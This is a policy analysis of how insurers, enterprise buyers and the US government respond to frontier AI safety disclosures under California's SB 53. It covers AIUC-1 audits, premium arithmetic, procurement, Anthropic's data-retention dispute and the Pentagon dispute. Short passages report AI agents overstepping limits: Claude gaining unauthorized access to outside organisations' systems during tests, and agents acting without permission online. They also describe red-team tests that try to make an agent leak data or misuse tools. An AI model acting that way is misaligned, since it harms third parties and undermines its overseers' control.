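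The auditor next collects evidence that the controls exist. The start-up has to show, among other things, that the agent can reach only the data it needs, that someone approves important changes, and that there is a plan for when the agent causes a customer a large loss. The start-up also has to check its model supplier's data handling, security and legal compliance. A safety framework could help with the compliance check, since a large developer without one would be breaking SB 53. But AIUC doesn't mention frameworks there, or list the developer's past incidents among the things to check.

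Two other controls, F001 and F002, are much closer to the subject of the disclosure laws because they concern the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As evidence, AIUC asks for "results of testing from foundation model developer" on the model's dangerous capabilities and the measures that limit them. The developer's transparency report is the obvious place to find those results, so a company seeking insurance can submit a document that SB 53 requires the developer to publish.

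The developer's report may not help an underwriter much. AIUC's text sets no pass mark for the developer's results, so a start-up could apparently satisfy the control with a report that shows a worrying capability, as long as it also describes safeguards. The toxic release register had the same weakness. Every customer of the same model can also submit the same report, so it can't help an underwriter tell a careful start-up from a careless one. AIUC could already draw on voluntary reports when it launched its standard in 2025, so the law only makes the supply of such results more dependable.

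The technical test comes after the evidence and is run on the agent itself, so testers don't need the developer's documents. They try to make the agent issue a refund it shouldn't, reveal another customer's data, invent a policy or use a tool beyond its authority. A model with an excellent safety record can still cause large losses if the start-up lets it issue unlimited refunds.

AIUC made the same point to the Financial Stability Board, writing that model cards and system cards "may inform due diligence" but can't show that a bank has configured and controlled a particular AI system properly. AIUC earns money from testing and disclosed its commercial interest in this view, but it is still right about the refunds.

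According to whyyoushouldjoin's favourable profile, *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, AIUC ties its insurance terms to the audit results and requires problems in riskier systems to be fixed first. Outsiders can't see how much each result changes the price, or whether the developer's test results change it at all.

The certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests at least every three months. A change of model during that time could make the old results useless. In its advice to regulators, AIUC listed a new model version and a newly identified capability among the changes that should make a bank reassess its system. If AIUC applies that advice to its own policyholders, an underwriter could use the new model's transparency report, which would be published no later than the model itself, to decide which tests to repeat first.

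The value of certification depends on how strict the checks are. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The customer chooses the auditor and decides which agent to certify, and for some controls, including the two on catastrophic misuse, paperwork alone can be enough. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on a badly tested agent. This gives them an incentive to test carefully, but a weaker one if the established insurers behind the policies bear most of the losses.

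### What other underwriters ask

Testudo works much faster. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour from "high-level factors" about the base model provider, the application and the customer's business. That is too little time to read a long safety framework for each quote, but Testudo could study each developer once and give its model a score to use in every later quote. Because the provider's name already affects the quote, a developer with a bad reputation could in principle make its customers' insurance more expensive. Lewin-Smith did not say what distinguishes a good provider from a bad one.

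Jeff Kulikowski of the insurer Westfield Specialty said in Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* (2026) that his team has researched underlying models such as Gemini and ChatGPT, and looks at their tendency to produce discriminatory outputs or lead to fraud claims. Transparency reports sometimes contain tests for bias, so his team may have used them. But the summaries that SB 53 requires wouldn't show whether a model rejects too many qualified loan applicants.

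Bryan Boyle of the insurer MSIG says that at renewal, underwriters also ask customers where their data comes from, who can override the model, and what their contracts with AI suppliers say about liability. Michael von Gablenz, who runs AI insurance at Munich Re and HSB, thinks that "adding new underwriting questions is not sufficient". His team employs research scientists to work out how to measure the risk of models whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Munich Re needs an error rate, which a questionnaire won't provide, because it sells cover for poor performance.

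### What a better estimate is worth

Suppose an insurer thinks the start-up has a 2% chance each year of a $1 million claim. The expected loss is 0.02 × $1,000,000, or $20,000. The insurer also has to pay brokers and staff, and earn a return on its capital. If 60% of the premium goes to claims, then:

premium = expected loss ÷ 0.60

| Yearly chance of a $1 million claim | Expected loss | Premium |
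|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| 2% | $20,000 | About $33,300 |
| 2.5% | $25,000 | About $41,700 |

If the underwriter lowers the estimate from 2% to 1.5% because of good documents, the start-up saves about $8,300 a year. The developer receives none of this, even if its transparency report was the reason for the discount. It could try to charge more for a model that is cheaper to insure. If 10,000 customers each saved $8,300 and the developer somehow collected all of it through higher prices, it would gain $83 million a year, or about 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

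If a worrying disclosure instead raised the estimate to 2.5%, the start-up would pay $8,300 more. For a customer that spends $200,000 a year on the model, this is like a 4% price rise. It might decide the choice between two otherwise equal models, but few companies would rebuild a working product over it, and the developer could offset it by cutting its price by 4%.

Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, argues that underwriters will discipline the use of AI faster than any framework document. This seems to overestimate the effect of price when premiums are this size. Refusing cover is a stronger tool, as cyber insurers showed when they turned away companies without multi-factor authentication. A start-up that was refused cover would have to fix its agent or change its model if its large customers insisted on insurance.

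The insurer would also struggle to check whether its discount was right. Suppose companies with better documents have a true claim rate of 1.5% and the others have a rate of 2%. The insurer would need about 10,800 policy-years of data from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A young specialist insurer might take many years to collect that much data, and by then its customers would be using very different models.

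### Lawsuits, incidents and tests

Insurers without enough claims of their own have to base their estimates on other data. Testudo uses software that scans American court cases to see where liability comes from. It also collects information on regulatory developments and reported incidents, according to Reinsurance News. Lawsuits are a sensible starting point because the insurer pays for them, they name the parties and the alleged harm, and they are public.

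Lawsuits are less useful for calculating a probability. Testudo's figure of a 137% rise in generative AI cases, which Atrium cited when it agreed to back the policies, doesn't account for growth in companies' use of AI. If that use grew faster than the number of cases, the risk per company fell. Many disputes end privately before anyone files a case, and those that reach court may take years to produce a figure for damages. Some of the largest cases also concern how developers obtained their training data, so they are a poor guide to the risk for a shop that uses a chatbot.

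Incident databases include harms that never reached a court. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that wants to supply AI risk evidence to underwriters, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and judged whether a standard cybersecurity control would have helped in each. She found that none would have helped in 329 cases (92%) and that existing controls would have partly helped in the other 28 (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

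The exact percentage depends on Kenneally's judgement and on which incidents reached the press, but her explanation is convincing. Multi-factor authentication can confirm that an authorised employee is using an AI system, but not that the system's answer is correct. The controls that insurers demanded after the ransomware losses would therefore do little to prevent many AI claims, and underwriters need different evidence.

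Incident counts also lack a denominator, the number of businesses using AI. If a million businesses were using AI that year, 357 incidents would mean a yearly rate of less than 0.04% per business. If only one incident in 50 became public, the true rate would be about 1.8%, close to the 2% in the premium example. An underwriter could justify either rate, and the higher one would make the premium 50 times as large.

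A common way of describing incidents would help insurers separate failures of the model from mistakes by the company that set it up. AIUC proposes that financial institutions record the source of each failure, its consequences, how long it took to detect, and which control limited the damage, and that they record near misses too. California's incident summaries won't help insurers much in making this distinction, because they will leave out ordinary failures.

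Testing produces figures in days instead of years. If an insurer gives an agent 10,000 realistic tasks and it fails 200, the failure rate is 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. The underwriter still has to guess how many failures a customer would notice and how many of those would lead to a claim, and a test can't include every trick that a real fraudster will try. But testing measures the actual agent in its actual setting, which is why specialist insurers put more effort into tests than into reading developers' documents. Harbor's plan to monitor agents continuously could improve on testing, since it would record both the failures and the total number of actions.

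Kenneally found that specialist policies mostly cover frequent losses of limited size. A smaller group of incidents involved deaths, hostile states or failures across many companies at once, and she thought those losses would be hard to absorb through ordinary insurance. Safety frameworks focus on such incidents, so they have most to offer where insurers sell the least cover.

### Directors' and officers' insurance

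A frontier developer buys its own directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance to protect its leaders against lawsuits. The developer, rather than its customers, would therefore pay any increase in the premium, and the accuracy of its safety framework could directly affect the insurer's losses.

In October 2025 Sarah Abrams, head of claims at the insurer Baleen Specialty, suggested that D&O insurers consider whether SB 53 increases the risk of claims against executives and boards. A hypothetical case illustrates her reasoning. A listed developer promises in its framework to test every model for dangerous cyber abilities before its own staff use it widely. The company falls behind schedule, skips the tests for one model and tells its board in a memo. The model then damages an outside company's systems, the omission becomes public and the developer's share price falls by 15%.

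Shareholders who bought while the promise was public could now claim that it misled them. Others could sue the directors on the company's behalf for failing in their oversight duty. Under Delaware law they would usually have to show bad faith, for example that the directors knowingly ignored a serious warning. Such cases are hard to win, but the memo would help. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or misleading statements, so shareholders might also have internal complaints to use as evidence.

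SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Shareholders can't sue under SB 53, so the framework matters to a D&O insurer mainly as a specific, recorded promise that shareholders can use in claims under other laws.

Abrams compares this to SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers compromised in 2020. The company had described its security practices in a statement on its website. Shareholders sued, and it settled for $26 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission also sued. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the Commission's case but let the claims about the website statement proceed, and the Commission dropped them in November 2025. A public statement about safety can therefore lead to an expensive claim, even if regulators sometimes drop their own cases.

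Abrams is less convincing when she suggests that a chatbot's alleged role in a teenager's death would probably count as a reportable incident under SB 53. The law's definition seems too narrow for that, unless the developer had lost control of the model or another listed condition applied.

By May 2026, D&O insurers were thinking about AI, but the specialists who spoke to Risk & Insurance were more concerned with "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its AI abilities to raise its share price. Ray Ash of Westfield Specialty said that such claims were becoming more common, and he wanted boards to discuss their AI exposures at every meeting and record what they did about them. His advice would suit a frontier developer, but it was meant for companies in general. Anthropic's prospectus mentioned the rising cost of D&O cover, but this is weak evidence that SB 53 had an effect, because any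 company preparing to sell $80 billion of shares would expect to pay more.

Suppose an insurer read a developer's framework, doubted it and added $50 million to the yearly premium. That would be a very large increase, but Anthropic earned that much about every six and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026. Directors might care more about losing cover altogether, since they could then have to pay for their own defence if the company couldn't. An insurer could use that worry to insist on an independent check of the framework before the board approves it.

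But a developer can satisfy an insurer that fears a false promise either by keeping the promise or by promising less. In a framework, a commitment to "consider" further tests is much harder to break than a commitment to run them, and it is cheaper to follow. SB 53 requires developers to cover certain topics but leaves them much freedom over how firmly they commit. Pressure from D&O insurers could therefore make developers more careful, or it could just lead them to word their frameworks more cautiously.

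## Questionnaires, certificates and contracts of companies that buy AI

A large customer can ask a frontier developer almost anything before signing a contract, and the developer has a strong reason to answer because it wants the sale. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic had nearly 2,000 customers paying at least $1 million a year when it filed its prospectus. If safety frameworks and transparency reports affect such purchases, the effect should show in the questions buyers ask, their survey answers, or cases where they stopped buying.

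### How a bank checks an AI supplier

Suppose a bank wants to use a frontier developer's model to summarise loan files. Its procurement staff send the developer a questionnaire. Security specialists check the answers, lawyers negotiate the contract, and a manager monitors the service until the bank decides whether to renew. The main US bank regulators described a similar sequence in joint guidance in June 2023. They also advised banks to plan, before signing with a supplier, how they would replace it.

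Companies mostly keep their own questionnaires private, but regulators and industry groups publish the rules and templates behind many of them.

| Document | Who wrote it | What buyers ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on third-party relationships, 2023 | US bank regulators | Security, subcontractors, audit rights, indemnities, insurance, a way to end the contract |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act, applied since January 2025 | European Union | Where data is kept, help after an incident, an exit plan for important services |
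| Business associate agreement | US health privacy regulators | Limits on the use of patient data; notice of a breach within 60 days |
| Applied Model Card, 2025 | Coalition for Health AI, an industry group | Intended use, known risks and biases, performance |
| AI questionnaire, 2025 | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group | Data handling, access, security of the model and its supply chain |

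All of these first appeared before California passed SB 53 in September 2025, so their original versions could not have named it. Later versions might, and some companies may already ask for a safety framework privately. But no widely used template appears to require a safety framework or ask whether a developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Many contracts do require the supplier to obey the law, which includes SB 53 even if the contract doesn't name it. A developer that broke its framework could therefore also be breaching its contracts with customers, who can sue for breach of contract but not under SB 53.

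Buyers ask mainly about losses they could suffer themselves. The bank wants to know whether the developer will train on its loan files, who can read them, how often the service fails and who pays if a summary infringes somebody's copyright. Neither a transparency report nor a framework covers most of these questions. The report can help the bank understand the model's intended uses and known limits. The framework describes how the developer protects its model weights, which a security specialist might take as a sign of how it protects everything else.

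Incident rules differ in purpose in the same way. Under American banking rules, a technology supplier must tell its bank customers as soon as possible about a security incident that is likely to disrupt their service for four hours or more. Under SB 53, a developer reports incidents to California, which keeps the reports confidential. If a developer's model broke into a stranger's computer during a test without affecting a bank customer's data or service, the developer might not have to notify the bank.

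Contracts also leave much of the risk of a very large loss with the buyer. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to defend business customers against certain copyright claims. For most other losses, capping the vendor's liability at one year's fees, as OpenAI's standard terms do, would leave the bank to bear nearly all of the damage. A large bank can negotiate a higher limit but is very unlikely to get an unlimited one. So the bank has reason to care how safe the model is. Its easiest response is to restrict what the model can do, for example by letting it read loan files but not approve loans.

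### What certificates show

A supplier with the right certificate can skip many of these questions. The most common in American software purchasing is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls and, if the company wishes, its controls over matters such as privacy and availability. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months. Many large companies won't give confidential data to a cloud service without a SOC 2 report.

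Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have SOC 2 reports, so a buyer can't use the reports to decide which of the three is safest. SOC 2 also doesn't cover promises to pause dangerous training, so a developer could drop such a promise and still get a perfect report.

ISO 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, comes closer to the subject of the disclosure laws. An auditor checks that a company has an AI policy, assesses its AI's risks and effects on people, assigns responsibility and corrects failures. Microsoft requires the certificate from some of its AI suppliers. The standard sets no threshold that a model must meet, so a company can hold the certificate while selling a model with dangerous abilities. But a developer could lose the certificate for ignoring its own safety framework if an auditor recorded that as a failure of management, though no such case is publicly known.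 The developer could then fail a buyer's checklist even if nobody at the buyer had read the framework.

AIUC-1, the insurance start-up's standard for AI agents, is the newest of the three and probably has the least influence so far. It is more useful to a company that sells an agent than to the developer of the underlying model, because the certificate covers a particular agent. Sellers advertise it, but there is little public evidence that large buyers refuse agents without it.

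### Documentation that passes through another company

Many businesses buy a claims tool or a legal assistant from a software company that builds on a model, and never deal with a frontier developer themselves. Only the software company can ask for the documentation that the EU AI Act provides for. It includes the model's intended tasks, release date, licence, architecture, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. Most of this is what an engineer needs to connect the model to a product.

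The software company can include some of these facts in its own manual or its answers to a buyer's questionnaire, as long as it leaves out the confidential parts. The buyer then sees a statement about the claims tool and may not know which parts came from the model's developer. Nobody has published figures on how many software companies request the documentation, or cases in which it determined whether a sale went ahead. The documentation may still prevent some bad purchases, for instance if an engineer learns from it that the model's licence forbids the intended use.

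Buyers can also pay analysts to read disclosures for them. In the week Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the consultancy Forrester prepared an update for clients on how to discuss the release with their boards, according to its *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026). If such analysts read transparency reports, the reports could influence purchases without being mentioned anywhere in the buyer's files.

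### What buyers say matters to them

Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 AI platform decision-makers from the first half of 2026. Reliability and false answers were a top challenge for 55% of organisations, and privacy and security for 53%. The most common measures of success were higher productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). The exact percentages deserve some caution because Futurum consults for technology companies, including some it discusses, and a language model wrote the page without an editor's review.

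Respondents' answers are consistent with the published questionnaires. Reliability and privacy are safety concerns in an ordinary sense, but a company that worries about false answers because it wants fewer mistakes in its invoices could be satisfied with a developer that had no credible plan for what to do if it lost control of a model. Respondents were also describing challenges in adopting AI, not their reasons for choosing one supplier over another.

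Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers in mid-2025. It found that 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and the rest had changed nothing. Menlo had an interest in showing that Anthropic's customers were loyal, and the market has changed a lot since.

Buyers also worry about price. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price* identified price and data retention as two big issues that Fable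 5.1 was meant to address.

### The dispute over keeping customers' data

The dispute over data retention is the clearest public case of business customers changing what a frontier developer does. Before June 2026, some customers had zero data retention contracts, under which Anthropic did not keep their prompts or the model's responses. From 9 June, Anthropic required those customers to let it keep this data for 30 days if they wanted to use its newest models, even when they bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

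Anthropic explained the rule as a safety measure. Someone planning a cyberattack can split it into many small tasks across several sessions and accounts. Each request may look harmless, so a system that checks every request separately and then deletes it can miss the attack. Keeping the data for a month lets the developer connect the requests. It also helps catch thieves who have stolen a company's login details.

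The data retention requirement had kept financial, healthcare and legal firms from adopting the models, and Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because it didn't want to expose its private questions. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the requirement.

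Less than three months after the launch, Anthropic changed course. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Banks and others explained that if they added another company that stores their data, they had to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts. Some also work under strict rules on who may see legal documents, inside information or reports on drug safety.

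Anthropic runs the monitoring on data that stays in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with keys the customer can control. Automated systems look for serious misuse over time and send warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. No Anthropic employee has to read anything. The service is free, though the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. Wells Fargo said in a testimonial that it had received "exactly what we asked for". Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that, by 23 November, business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

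This is much better evidence of buyer influence than a survey answer. Customers knew about a policy, declined to buy or restricted use because of it, and got the developer to change its terms. But they were reacting to a contract term that affected their own data, and no safety framework or incident report seems to have influenced them. Anthropic kept releasing stronger models throughout.

Customers' demands also conflicted with a safeguard. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so for some months it gave up the monitoring over time that it had called necessary. The final design may restore most of that protection. A bank will want to be warned if a thief is using its password, but warning the customer makes less sense if the person misusing the model also controls the company's account. Anthropic hasn't published the criteria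 its systems use to identify an attack, so outsiders can't easily judge how much protection remains.

The episode shows why buyers' interests can't substitute for the public's. The bank bears the burden of having confidential data stored elsewhere, while most of the people a cyberattack would harm are not Anthropic's customers. Customers might still welcome other safety measures, such as better protection against a model deleting their files.

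### After accidents and broken promises

Anthropic's experience suggests that buyers do not punish unsafe developers. On 30 July 2026, the company admitted that Claude had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests, as CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* describes. No customer appears to have said publicly that it left because of this, and Anthropic's revenue still grew by nearly half between the second quarter and the third.

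Growth did slow, and the incidents could have contributed. Mowshowitz offers other explanations, including the retention rule, disappointing models and a strong competing model from OpenAI. He also mentions claims that customers use AI less in summer. Nobody outside Anthropic can separate these causes, and a company that moved some of its work elsewhere after July would have had no reason to announce it.

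Anthropic and OpenAI reacted more visibly than their customers did, and no cancelled contract prompted them to. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies temporarily stopped some reinforcement learning after their agents had acted without permission on the internet.

A leak of account information from Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's service for large organisations, concerned buyers more directly. In November, 최 (2026) reported in *앤트로픽 기업 계정 정보 유출 후폭풍⋯클로드 고객 기업들 '노심초사'* that about 100 companies in South Korea were affected. Corporate customers checked whether they were affected and waited for the results of an inquiry by the country's privacy regulator. The retailer CJ OnStyle found that it was not affected. Samsung SDS, which provides the service to 70,000 employees of Samsung companies, said it could not confirm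 whether it was. One customer advised checking defences against phishing emails. The article appeared during the inquiry and mentioned no customers leaving, so it gives little evidence of what customers did later.

Companies can act faster when their own secrets are at stake. Samsung Electronics banned staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools in 2023, after its engineers put confidential source code into ChatGPT. No disclosure law was involved. Three years later, other Samsung companies were using a competing chatbot on a very large scale, which suggests that such a ban may last only until a supplier offers acceptable terms.

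Buyers have reacted even less visibly to changes in safety frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. In April it overtook OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to Axios, which cited data from the payment card provider Ramp. Buyers therefore didn't abandon Anthropic in large numbers. But its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons also became a public dispute in February, and may have attracted customers who admired the refusal. Models and prices also changed. These overlapping events make it impossible to tell whether the weaker commitment lost Anthropic any sales.

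Customers sometimes restrict a supplier for reasons unrelated to safety. *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that the two companies wanted to depend less on other companies' AI. Both develop models that compete with Claude, so it would be a mistake to count their decision as a response to Anthropic's safety record. Microsoft's restriction in June, by contrast, came from a specific objection to data retention.

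Governments can interrupt supply too. In June, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, as Fortune (2026) reports. Companies that had built products on either model lost access, whether or not they were worried about safety. Such interruptions give buyers a reason to keep a second supplier ready, which would also make it easier to leave the first after an accident.

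### What Anthropic told investors about its customers

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a safety failure could hurt it more than it would other developers because it mostly serves businesses, and that some customers may have chosen it for its position on safety. If that is right, its reputation for safety has commercial value, and damaging news in a mandated disclosure could reduce that value. According to Nolan, the company also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases.

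The warnings are weak evidence of what buyers do, since lawyers list even unlikely risks in a prospectus. Words such as "could" and "may" don't show how likely a risk is. Anthropic also benefits if people believe that customers value safety, because it presents itself as the safer supplier. A count of lost contracts, with the customers' reasons, would be much stronger evidence.

The prospectus is more useful where it describes past events. Anthropic discussed the retention problem there, Mowshowitz notes, and had redesigned a safeguard because of it. The company was therefore very likely losing sales because of customers' objections, although we can't tell from this how many.

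The sales figures also help customers judge how much influence they have. In 2025, two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, no single customer provided more than 10%, and the five largest together provided about 25%. An ordinary bank therefore has little power alone. Even if it spent $10 million a year, Anthropic earned that much in about 80 minutes in the third quarter. Any of the five largest customers would have more influence, as would a group of banks that made the same demand at once. Eight members of a security association for large financial companies did something like that in the retention dispute, when they worked with Anthropic on who should hold the data and the keys, and when a person might look at the data.

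### How easily customers can switch

In principle, Anthropic's customers can leave easily. Fried notes that many of them pay for what they use and make no multi-year commitment. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers. A customer that buys Claude from Amazon or Google can often choose another developer's model in the same online catalogue, under a contract its lawyers have already approved.

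After switching models, the bank in the earlier example would have to rewrite its instructions, test the new model on old loan files, and check that the summaries don't leave out a debt the old model would have caught. If it uses agents, it would also have to set their permissions again and find out how the new model behaves when a task goes wrong. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, thinks Anthropic has to become so embedded in customers' work that switching would be almost impossible. The more Anthropic succeeds at this, the less a safety framework can affect a renewal, because the customer would have to accept months of disruption to act on what it read.

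A buyer can reduce this problem by testing two models from the start and sending some work to each. After a worrying disclosure about one model, it could shift more work to the other without rebuilding anything. But a company that uses two models for reliability may never shift work to punish a developer for breaking a safety promise.

When a customer does switch, the money usually goes to another developer. Suppose customers move $100 million of yearly spending from a developer that puts 40% of its revenue into training to one that puts in 50% (both percentages are invented). The first has $40 million less for training and the second has $50 million more, so total spending on training rises by $10 million. A switch in the opposite direction would reduce it by $10 million. Either way, the effect on scaling across the industry is much smaller than the lost sale, though the switch might still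 improve safety if the new developer is more careful.

Spending on training would fall further if customers used less AI or moved to freely available models whose makers earn little from them. Rogers expects businesses to move to such models because of price. A disclosure that made buyers distrust all frontier models could have a similar effect, but a safety framework describes only one company's practices, so it is more likely to send buyers to a competitor.

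Losing a sale also does not necessarily slow a developer, at least at first. Anthropic has committed to years of minimum payments for computing power, whether or not it uses all of it. If a large customer left, Anthropic could use some of the chips that had served that customer for research or training. The lost income would affect it later, when it had to decide how much computing power to order next.

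## The US government as a buyer

The US government can put a demand into every federal agency's contracts at once, whereas a bank can question only its own suppliers. The government can also punish a supplier in ways that no bank can. Since December 2025 it has done both to AI developers.

### The documents agencies must request

The White House budget office sets rules for how agencies buy large language models. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, Russell Vought (2025), told agencies which documents to request from vendors. The memorandum, usually called M-26-04, carries out President Trump's July 2025 executive order against "woke AI", which requires the government to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

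Suppose a federal pensions office wants a chatbot to answer retirees' questions. When it invites bids, it must ask each vendor for four things.

| Item | What it contains | Use in judging catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | What customers may and may not do with the model | Some, if it forbids work on weapons, for example |
| Model, system or data card | A summary of training, known risks, safeguards and test scores | Often considerable |
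| User resources | Tutorials and guides | Very little |
| Way to give feedback | A contact for reporting biased or false answers | Very little |

Federal agencies must obtain the card, which will often be the transparency report that developers have to publish under SB 53, a safety law. No private purchasing template appears to require buyers to obtain such a document. But Vought's list leaves out the safety framework, and the large developers were already issuing cards before SB 53.

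If the pensions office needs more, it can request the vendor's bias tests, the model's standing instructions, or a list of the outputs that its safety filters block. It can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with the rules of any non-federal government, which is worded broadly enough to include California and the EU. Vought advises agencies not to demand model weights. The contract should make the main requirements "material", so that the office can cancel it if the vendor breaks them and refuses to fix the breach.

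These requirements are meant to keep bias out of government chatbots. A model could be truthful and neutral by Vought's definition and still help someone make a biological weapon. The model card might describe that danger, but the agency buying the model has no instruction to look for it. Vought lets agencies use the documents more broadly to compare bids if they announce this in advance. An agency could therefore give points for protection against catastrophic misuse, though none is publicly known to have done so.

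Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Two weeks later, Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies must amend only where practicable. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* advised contractors to read new clauses carefully. Little public evidence has since emerged of how agencies apply the rules. Nobody has published a count of the cards agencies have collected, or named a vendor that lost a contract because of one. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such rules, lists the memorandum as in force until 11 December 2027, when it lapses unless the budget office extends it.

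### Anthropic's two limits

Vought exempted national security systems, so M-26-04 does not bind the Pentagon when it uses AI for intelligence or weapons. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the acceptable use policy, the first item on his list.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's dealings with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of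 Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or block a forbidden use, so it relied entirely on the contract.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do.

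On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Amodei that he had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

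Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

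### The government's reasons and the company's reply

Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memorandum. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company wanted a role in approving operations, had questioned one already under way, and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

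A military has good reason not to want a supplier interfering during a battle, but Anthropic showed the district court that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new one before they use it. The government offered no evidence against this and largely dropped the argument that Anthropic could interfere. It then argued that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral views into a model before delivering it. Nobody can yet inspect a large model from any developer well enough to rule that out, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other developers' models.

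The Pentagon could also have switched suppliers without punishing Anthropic, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei called the designation legally unsound and said it covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On that reading, the vast majority of customers could carry on as before, despite what Hegseth had announced online.

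### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different supply chain laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

In California, the district court blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had applied a law meant for saboteurs too broadly. The ruling covered Trump's order, Hegseth's wider ban and the designation under the first law, but left the Pentagon free to choose its own AI supplier.

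The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

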